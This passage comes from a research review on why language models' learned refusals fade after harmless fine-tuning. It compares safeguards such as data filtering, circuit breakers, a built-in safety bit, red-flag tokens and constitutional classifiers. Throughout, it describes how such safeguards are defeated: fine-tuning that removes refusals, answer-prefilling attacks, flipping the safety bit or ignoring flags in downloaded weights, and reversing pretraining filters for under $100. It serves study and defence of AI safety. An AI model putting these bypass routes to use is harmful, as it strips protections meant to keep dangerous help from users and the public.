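MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The LoRA add-on is "low-rank", meaning it is the product of two thin matrices. Guo and colleagues used a rank of 32. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an add-on of that rank has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

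The loss of refusals did not depend on one dataset or one kind of safety training. Attack success rose about as much after fine-tuning on 100 examples from Dolly, another harmless dataset. It reached 59.6% in a version of Llama trained on about 10,000 added safety examples, and 67% in a version that had learned to refuse through DPO. Guo and colleagues did not add safety training by RL or test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

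For comparison, they trained separate copies of the two models on SciQ, a set of science questions, or on MUSE-News, which asks about news articles and scores answers by their overlap with the correct text. These copies then went through the same training on 100 Alpaca examples:

| Skill and model | Original score | After training on the skill | After 100 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
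| SciQ, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| MUSE-News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| MUSE-News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

Llama's science accuracy fell by 13.5 points, while its attack success rate rose by 85.7 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning damages refusals disproportionately.

### Is the comparison fair?

The science result is weak evidence about trained skills, because Llama was slightly better at SciQ before its science training than after it. It later lost mostly knowledge it had before that training. Only Qwen's score on MUSE-News clearly improved with fine-tuning. It rose by 7.3 points and then fell by 1.5, so the model kept about four fifths of the gain. The loss was much larger for refusals. On StrongREJECT, the version with 10,000 safety examples went from 44.8% safe to 90.5%, then dropped to 47.0% after the harmless training, losing about 95% of the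 gain.

That contrast supports Guo and colleagues, but it comes from one skill in one model. In two of the other cases, the later training erased more than the original gain, as it did with refusals, although those two gains were only about two points.

The damage to Llama also went well beyond safety. Its MMLU score fell 14 points, about a third of its original 41.5-point margin over the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. We would expect an update that does this much harm to general knowledge to damage many behaviours. The results for Qwen and for LoRA are better evidence that refusals are lost more easily than other skills. Qwen lost only 3 points on MMLU while its refusals collapsed, and Llama with LoRA lost none while its attack success rate rose to 24.5%.

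Models learn general knowledge from pretraining on trillions of tokens but learn refusals from far less data, so the two are unlikely to be equally durable.

The content of the later examples may also matter. Each of the 100 Alpaca examples shows a model answering a request instead of refusing it, but none favours a particular wrong answer in science. Suppose a model's raw score for opening with a refusal is 2 higher than its score for complying. If these are the only two options, it refuses with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. If the new examples lower the difference by 4 on every request, to −2, the probability drops to 0.12. Changes of the same size to the science scores would leave many answers as they were if the changes had no consistent direction.

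One experiment in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by adding random noise to a safety-trained model's weights instead of training it on more examples. As the noise increased, refusals disappeared while the model's general usefulness declined only slowly. Random noise does not favour compliance, so refusals do seem more delicate than general usefulness. But general usefulness again draws heavily on pretraining, and nobody added noise to a model with another narrow, fine-tuned habit to see whether that habit or refusal failed first.

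### Recognition without refusal

Guo and colleagues think a model still recognises harm after the later training, but that the link from recognition to refusal no longer controls the answer. They call this link "routing" and place it in the last layers of the network.

To look for a surviving refusal signal, they applied the model's output layer to the activations at each earlier layer, which roughly shows which words the model would favour if it stopped there. They subtracted the highest score among a set of compliant words from the highest score among a set of refusal words. In the safe model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After the harmless training, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

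This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate, but the surviving signal may come largely from pretraining rather than safety training.

They also moved activations between the two models. For the same harmful request, they copied the safe model's activations at one layer, just before the first word of the answer, into the fine-tuned model. They measured the effect as

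$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{broken}}}{m_{\text{safe}} - m_{\text{broken}}}$$

where each $m$ is the final gap between the refusal and compliance scores. If the gap were +6 in the safe model, −4 in the broken one and 1 after copying, the effect would be 0.5. Copying the last layer's activations gave an effect of 96.9%. Copying in the other direction made the safe model favour compliance.

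The method almost guarantees this figure. Only a rescaling step and the output layer come after the last layer, so copying the last layer's activations transfers nearly everything that determines the next word. The result would be much the same wherever the damage had occurred. The effects at earlier layers are more informative. They were smaller and grew with depth, which is consistent with damage in the late layers, but they could also have grown because copying at a later layer carries over more of the safe model's computation.

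#### Sensitivity to small weight changes

Their other evidence concerns how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. If the weights move a short distance $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, the model's answers change by roughly

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\alpha^2$$

where $\lambda$ measures the sensitivity in that direction. Guo and colleagues estimated the largest $\lambda$ in each part of the network. In one part of the last layer, the 100 harmless examples raised it 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers. Sensitivity for refusals was also concentrated in fewer directions.

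Some of that difference may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The estimate averages squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. When a model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to that token's raw score is 0.01 in size. At a probability of 0.1, it is 0.9, and its square is 8,100 times as large. So a model that stops refusing will tend to look more sensitive on this measure, while a model that still answers science questions correctly will not. This doesn't explain why sensitivity rose in the last layers but fell in the middle ones, and that pattern is the part of the result that best supports the routing account.

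### Ten examples to restore refusals

A little further training can restore lost refusals. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Even without changing the weights, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut Llama's attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9%.

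Qi and colleagues found that base models also continue a refusal once someone starts it, so the effect of the opening phrase is weak evidence that safety training survived. The ten examples are better evidence, but a proper control would give the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* comes closer to that control. The researchers trained base models to answer safely, reversed the training with unsafe answers, and then trained them on safe answers again. They began the last stage from checkpoints that scored about the same on safety as the original base models. Models with more safety training in the first stage relearned faster, so some trace of that training had survived even though their behaviour no longer showed it.

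The same pattern appeared in models trained to write positive or negative film reviews and in models trained to misbehave. A misaligned model became well behaved after a few training steps on harmless data, then quickly returned to misbehaving when trained on the bad examples again. Fast loss and relearning therefore seem to be general features of fine-tuning.

#### A forgotten skill unrelated to safety

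Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, show most clearly that models can also lose skills other than refusal quickly. They pretrained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and universities, and then fine-tuned it to answer questions about those people. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

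Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this after the first 150 updates on the new people, and to 96% when they did it after all the updates. The model could not have relearned the missing facts from questions about other people, so it must have kept them and lost the ability to use them in its answers. This closely resembles what Guo and colleagues propose for refusals.

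Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B Chat. Ten examples that recast the model as an absolutely obedient assistant lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten refusals raised it to about 99%.

The two groups disagree about where the damage happens. Zheng and colleagues trace it to the bottom layers, nearest the input, and freezing those layers raised accuracy on earlier tasks from 11% to 44%. Guo and colleagues trace it to the top layers. The groups used different models and tasks, so both could be right, but where the damage to refusals happens is still uncertain.

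### Rival explanations

#### Conflicting gradients

Harmless examples might happen to push the weights in a direction that weakens refusals. If $g_{\text{safe}}$ and $g_{\text{task}}$ are the gradients of the safety loss and the new task's loss, one small training step of size $\eta$ changes the safety loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}$$

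With $g_{\text{safe}} = (1, 0)$, $g_{\text{task}} = (-0.5, 2)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the safety loss rises by 0.05. If $g_{\text{task}}$ were (0, 2) instead, the step would leave the safety loss unchanged.

On this account, training on examples with little conflict should protect refusals. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful examples, then trained Llama on the 100 least similar. Attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% after training on random examples. With another ranking method, the low-conflict examples sometimes reduced safety more than random ones did. Conflict therefore seems to affect how much safety a model loses, but avoiding it doesn't prevent the loss.

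But a ranking made before training can't detect conflicts that develop later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that early updates may avoid the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss can then steer later updates into them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) similarly describes models drifting gradually towards harmful behaviour during harmless training.

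#### Aggressive training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues blame poor training settings for much of the safety lost in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly with common settings, 16% of harmful requests succeeded. Adjusting the step size, the batch size and the number of passes over the data lowered this to under 5%, and the model became slightly more useful. Averaging the weights over the course of training lowered it further, to 2.7%.

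Poorly chosen training settings could explain part of Guo and colleagues' result. Their step size for the harmless training was 2.5 times the one they had used for safety training, and the large drop in Llama's MMLU score suggests it was too high. But better settings did not solve the problem for every model in Kim, Kwak and colleagues' tests. Attack success fell from 63% to 13% for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and from 49% to 18% for Phi-3, but the tuned Llama model still failed on 49% of jailbreak-style requests, down from 58%.

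Gentle settings can also reduce accuracy on the new task. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a larger step size usually gave better accuracy on that task but also a greater loss of safety. Mistral, which had the weakest refusals at the start, lost much of its safety even with small steps.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA and chose settings by accuracy on the new task, as a practitioner would. Training Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems raised its accuracy from 46% to 68%, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. Training on science questions with written reasoning lowered the harmful rate to 3.6%. Safety often got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not explain why.

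A measurement error can also make refusals look more fragile than they are. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these useless answers as unsafe. The results also depended on the test. After maths training, Llama looked safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

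#### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that a model tends to revert to what it learned in pretraining because the pretraining dataset is much larger than the safety dataset. They call this tendency elasticity.

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the safety data and $D_3$ a small new dataset, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model predicts $D_1$ and $D_2$. The core of their theorem implies that, for some positive constant $c$,

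$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} \;\ge\; c\,k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} \;>\; 0, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1$$

As the new dataset grows, the model gets worse at predicting both the pretraining data and the safety data, but it gets worse at the safety data about $k$ times faster, where $k$ is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the safety dataset. If pretraining used 15 trillion tokens and safety training used 15 million, $k$ would be one million. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring much further.

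They tested the idea by training models on safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost safety faster at first, then levelled off. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The theory predicts this because its inequality is not specific to safety, so any behaviour a model learns from a small dataset should be equally fragile.

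An important limitation of the theorem is that it describes one model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence. By the time someone fine-tunes a finished model, the pretraining data no longer directly affect the weights. The experiments also reversed the earlier training with opposite examples, so they don't show that harmless data would have the same effect.

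Dataset size can't be the whole explanation. Kim, Kwak and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on about 50,000 examples from either Alpaca or ORCA, both harmless datasets. Attack success reached 18.5% with Alpaca but only 0.2% with ORCA. Elasticity also doesn't explain why models that have lost their refusals relearn them faster after more safety training, since a model that had fully reverted would retain nothing that could speed up relearning.

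#### Repetitive refusals

Refusals may be fragile partly because many of them use the same words. In a simplified version of the theory in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, the pull away from safe behaviour grows with $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability that token $i$ comes next in a safe answer. The sum is 1 if every safe answer opens with the same word, and 0.1 if ten opening words are equally likely.

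To test this, the researchers trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed template to a variety of styles. Among models at the same level of safety, those trained on more repetitive refusals lost them faster, whether the later training data were unsafe answers or ordinary Alpaca instructions.

Refusals may also be easier to lose when the safety examples resemble the later data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, attack success was up to 10.33% higher when the safety examples resembled the later task than when they didn't. Later data also did more damage when it was narrow. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmless Alpaca examples from a cluster of mostly list requests gave a harmfulness score of 56%, compared with 41% for 100 examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data.

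### What unequal fragility would show

If refusals and another fine-tuned habit faded at the same rate, that would fit the view that safety training is ordinary fine-tuning. It wouldn't rule out a separate structure for refusals inside the network, because later training could damage that structure as quickly as it weakens the other habit.

If refusals did fade faster than other skills, the cause could still be ordinary, such as less training, more repetitive wording or later data that contradicted them. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements lasted through later RL that also rewarded harmlessness, so what the later training rewards may matter a great deal. Refusals might also depend on a small part of the network, as Li and Kim suggest, which would make them easier to lose than a skill spread more widely. They would then differ from other skills in structure, though not in how they were trained.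 However, freezing the parts Li and Kim identified only reduced the loss of refusals.

The best data on many habits at once come from *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026), which fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights on mixtures of general and legal or medical data. Instruction tuning reduced formatting habits by 41% to 47% in the Llama and Gemma families, and some multilingual abilities by as much as 29%. Under DPO, refusal of unsafe requests fell by 1.1% in Qwen models and 7.1% in Llama models. These figures can't show whether formatting or refusal is lost more easily, because DPO generally caused smaller losses than instruction tuning. But they show that ordinary fine-tuning can substantially weaken a harmless habit such as formatting.

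A fair test would teach one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and another copy to refuse a harmless category, such as questions about cooking. Both copies would learn from the same number of examples with the same wording, reach the same reliability, and then go through the same later training on data that mentioned neither subject. If the second copy kept refusing cooking questions but the first began answering harmful requests, the difference would have to come from the subject matter, perhaps because pretraining had prepared the model differently for the two. If both copies stopped refusing at the same point, the fragility would be a property of learned refusals in general, not of safety training.

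## Safeguards that do add something beyond fine-tuning

Later training can weaken learned refusals, so some researchers have looked for safeguards that rely on them less. A developer can leave dangerous material out of pretraining, add a part to the network, train a model's activations instead of its answers, or put a separate classifier around the model. To count as more than fine-tuning, a safeguard should do something that training on more example refusals could not.

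### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Safety training usually teaches a model not to use knowledge it already has, while filtering the pretraining data aims to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. They searched the training text for terms linked to biological threats. In the stricter version, they dropped every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to choose which of the flagged documents to drop from the last part of training.

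The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge, and their general abilities showed no decline. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

Filtering changes the pretraining data but keeps the ordinary pretraining loss. It fits the broad view that safety comes from chosen data, but it isn't fine-tuning, and training on example refusals could not have the same effect. Ten examples can restore a lost refusal because the model still has most of what it needs, whereas a filtered model has to learn the missing facts from scratch.

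But filtering knowledge out of the training data does not teach a model to refuse. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. In other studies, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests.

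Filtering might make refusals harder to teach, if a model has to know about a danger to recognise it. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

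Rathi and Radford next trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. They think the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easier than judging harm.

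### Adding safety judgements to pretraining text

A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They kept useful warnings in the training text, such as that a certain drug leads to heart failure, but removed the reverse statements, which start from heart failure and name a drug that causes it. When an attacker supplied the start of the answer, the model trained on the filtered text still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought this close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

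An alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps most of the text and adds judgements to it. It splits each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each passage safe or unsafe. It inserts the label after the passage, and after an unsafe passage it also adds the marker that ends a text. The model therefore learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if that passage is unsafe. In the artificial world, this lowered the rate of harmful answers to 7.6%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions.

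They also trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real web text, including reflections in both pretraining and post-training, and compared it with a model trained on the same kind of reflections only in post-training. The first model caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the second, though slightly more of its warnings were false. It also continued to produce reflections for longer when the researchers fine-tuned both models on harmful examples.

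As with training on constitution documents, the loss is ordinary next-token prediction and only the text is new. The comparison suggests that safety data can do more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. But pretraining also included far more reflections, so the benefit could come from their number rather than their timing.

### A safety bit inside the network

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, changed the network itself. They added a module to the middle of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct that reads the whole request and computes a score $z$. The score sets a single "safety bit":

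$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The later layers receive this bit, and the model should help when it is 1 and refuse when it is 0. The researchers froze the original weights and trained the module to classify 36,000 requests as safe or unsafe. They then paired each of 9,000 ordinary requests with both a helpful answer and a stock refusal, setting the bit to 1 for the answer and 0 for the refusal. Because the request was the same in both cases, the model had to use the bit to choose the response.

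They tested the result on XSTest, setting the bit by hand or letting the module set it:

| Version | Safe requests answered | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the helpful answers only | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to 0 by hand | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set automatically | 32.8% | 99.5% |

This safeguard is a separate structure by design. Anyone with access to the network can read the bit and switch it, and what the later layers do depends on its value. Training on example refusals would not guarantee such a switch, whichever examples were used.

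The weak part is the judgement that sets the bit, which the module learned from labelled examples in the usual way. The module separated safe from unsafe requests almost perfectly on test data like its training data, but it refused the question about killing a Python process, apparently because of the word "kill". All the safe training requests came from one collection and all the unsafe ones from another, so the module may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. XSTest's safe requests are also written to sound dangerous, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false refusals than the table shows.

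The bit reduced average attack success on three sets of harmful questions from 24% to about 2%, but a module this cautious would block many attacks without identifying what makes them harmful. The change also damaged other abilities. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 36.1% to 24.0%, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of maths in the training data.

### A token that flags harm

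A model can also signal harm without refusing. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, gave models a special token to produce whenever their own answer becomes harmful. Software outside the model watches the token's probability and can block the answer before the user sees it. The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} + \alpha_2\,D_{\text{after}} + \alpha_3\,D_{\text{harmless}}$$

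The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}}$ is the usual SFT loss for the flag token, applied at many positions within harmful answers. The other two terms are KL divergences that keep the model close to the original, $D_{\text{after}}$ on the text after a flag and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ on harmless conversations. The constants $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_3$ weight the three terms. Training therefore has to change little besides the probability of the flag token, whereas teaching a refusal replaces the whole answer.

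On three small open models, refusals and flags together stopped nearly all attacks that supplied the start of an answer or sampled up to 16 answers. Scores on standard ability tests hardly changed. A simpler version that flagged only at the start of an answer did about as well against these attacks. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to remove its safety training, then reattached the flagging ability, which they had stored in a LoRA add-on. The simpler version did much worse in this test.

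The training is plainly fine-tuning, but the software that acts on the flag adds a further safeguard. It can keep a harmful answer from reaching the user even when the model fails to refuse.

### Circuit breakers

SFT and preference optimisation adjust the probabilities of answers, while circuit breakers adjust the activations behind them. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the best-known version, representation rerouting. In simplified form, its loss is

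$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a_\theta(x_s) - a_0(x_s) \rVert + c\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(a_\theta(x_h),\, a_0(x_h))\big)$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_\theta$ are the activations of the original model and the model in training, $x_s$ is harmless text, $x_h$ is harmful text, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term keeps activations on harmless text as they were. The right-hand term pushes activations on harmful text towards a right angle with the original ones. If the original activations were (3, 4), then (4, −3) would carry no penalty, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. After this change, the model has trouble continuing a harmful answer even if someone else has started it.

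This method is still further training on chosen examples, but its loss doesn't specify a target answer, so training on example refusals alone could not produce the same update. It comes closest to a distinct procedure of the training methods discussed here, although the same formula would disrupt answers about recipes as readily as answers about weapons if the training examples were about recipes.

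The 2024 paper reported that adding circuit breakers and other controls to Llama 3 8B reduced its harmful output by a factor of about 100. Independent results are more modest. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak defences, found that circuit breakers greatly reduced the success rate of most attacks, but not always to zero. Filters that check a model's internal state before it answers were more reliable.

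It is less clear whether circuit breakers survive later training. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, they stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which data filtering could not do, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid them. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they withstood fine-tuning meant to unlock a hidden ability, though according to the paper, stronger attacks do break them in jailbreak tests.

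### Classifiers around the model

A classifier that screens requests and answers does not change the model's weights. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 user conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

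Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three newer designs. Instead of checking requests and answers separately, the classifier reads each answer together with its request. To save computation, a cheap check then screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final design, the cheap check is a probe on the protected model's own activations:

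$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

The activations are $a$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The model has already computed $a$ to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

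| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | User requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final design refused about one user request in 2,000. In roughly 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

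The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness from the last step is less certain. The testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final design and found one serious failure. At the older design's failure rate, we would expect 3.7 such failures, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% if failures occurred independently. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. The new designs explain little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% in the 2025 report, since the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in this comparison.

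Developers make these classifiers by ordinary fine-tuning of language models, but the result is a new, separate component that can block an answer whether or not the protected model would have refused. The probe also makes new use of information already in the protected model. A model can internally represent content as harmful and still fail to refuse, and a probe can use that representation directly to block the answer.

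### Accidents, casual misuse and skilled adversaries

The value of a safeguard depends partly on whom it has to stop. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar distinguish three cases in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay written when Google's chatbot was called Bard. They use "model alignment" to mean changes to the model itself, chiefly RL on human feedback, and exclude filters that use a separate model from their argument.

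GPT-3 could accidentally produce offensive stereotypes for users who had not asked for them. According to the essay, alignment largely solved this problem and so made consumer chatbots possible.

Defences against casual misuse don't have to be perfect, because a teenager who wants help bullying someone will probably use an ordinary chatbot rather than install and modify an open model. Refusals make misuse harder, and the company can also monitor accounts and limit users' control over the model.

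Skilled or well-funded adversaries can avoid refusals. A government can train its own model, and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open model. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that stronger refusals won't stop these people, and that society should instead protect their likely targets, such as social media and software.

Their conclusion depends on whether the adversary can get an equally useful model without safeguards. For scams and disinformation, existing open models are already good enough, according to the essay. For tasks that need the most capable models, safeguards on a hosted model can deny help even to a skilled adversary until open models catch up. O'Brien and colleagues put that lag at six to twelve months in 2025.

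The essay also predates the products on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Those products are much harder to jailbreak than the essay describes, but partly because of their filters, so they do not refute a claim about refusals alone.

### Whether layers add up

A common reply to the weakness of any one safeguard is to use several. Suppose 20% of attacks get past a model's refusals and 10% get past a classifier. If the failures are independent, only 2% get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that check the same input:

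$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The failure rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, their standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. In this example, $s_1$ is 0.4 and $s_2$ is 0.3, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a combined failure rate of 8%, four times the rate if the failures were independent. With that correlation, adding refusals to the classifier lowers the failure rate only from 10% to 8%.

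Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, an older open model. A separate classifier had the largest effect, cutting attack success from 74% to 3%, though 19% of attacks of another type got past it. Five of the other safeguards made no clear difference. Attacks tended to succeed on the same harmful requests whichever safeguard they faced, but two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model overlapped about as much, so the pattern may only mean that some requests are easier to get answered.

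Combining safeguards also increases false alarms. All seven together refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% that Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from testing each one alone.

Layered safeguards can still help when they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than scores from two external classifiers. The probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than either did alone.

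### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Layers protect a model only while someone keeps them in place. A company that hosts a model runs the filters on its own computers, where users can't remove them. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. They can also ignore a red flag token, which is why Xhonneux and colleagues do not recommend their method for models whose weights can be downloaded. They can also set the safety bit to 1 and get roughly the original model's behaviour.

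Safety reflections also depend on the model's provider. Li and colleagues first assumed that the provider would mix a few safety examples into customers' training data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a reflection. With both measures, attacks succeeded 0% of the time after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, the rates rose to about 21% and 80%.

When developers filter pretraining data, they add no separate component that a user could remove, but a user can still train the model on the missing data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models, while largely preserving their performance on other proteins.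 But restoring the largest model's performance on viral proteins cost only $47 to $79 in computing time.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable training data. Getting that data may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests for their experiments cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.
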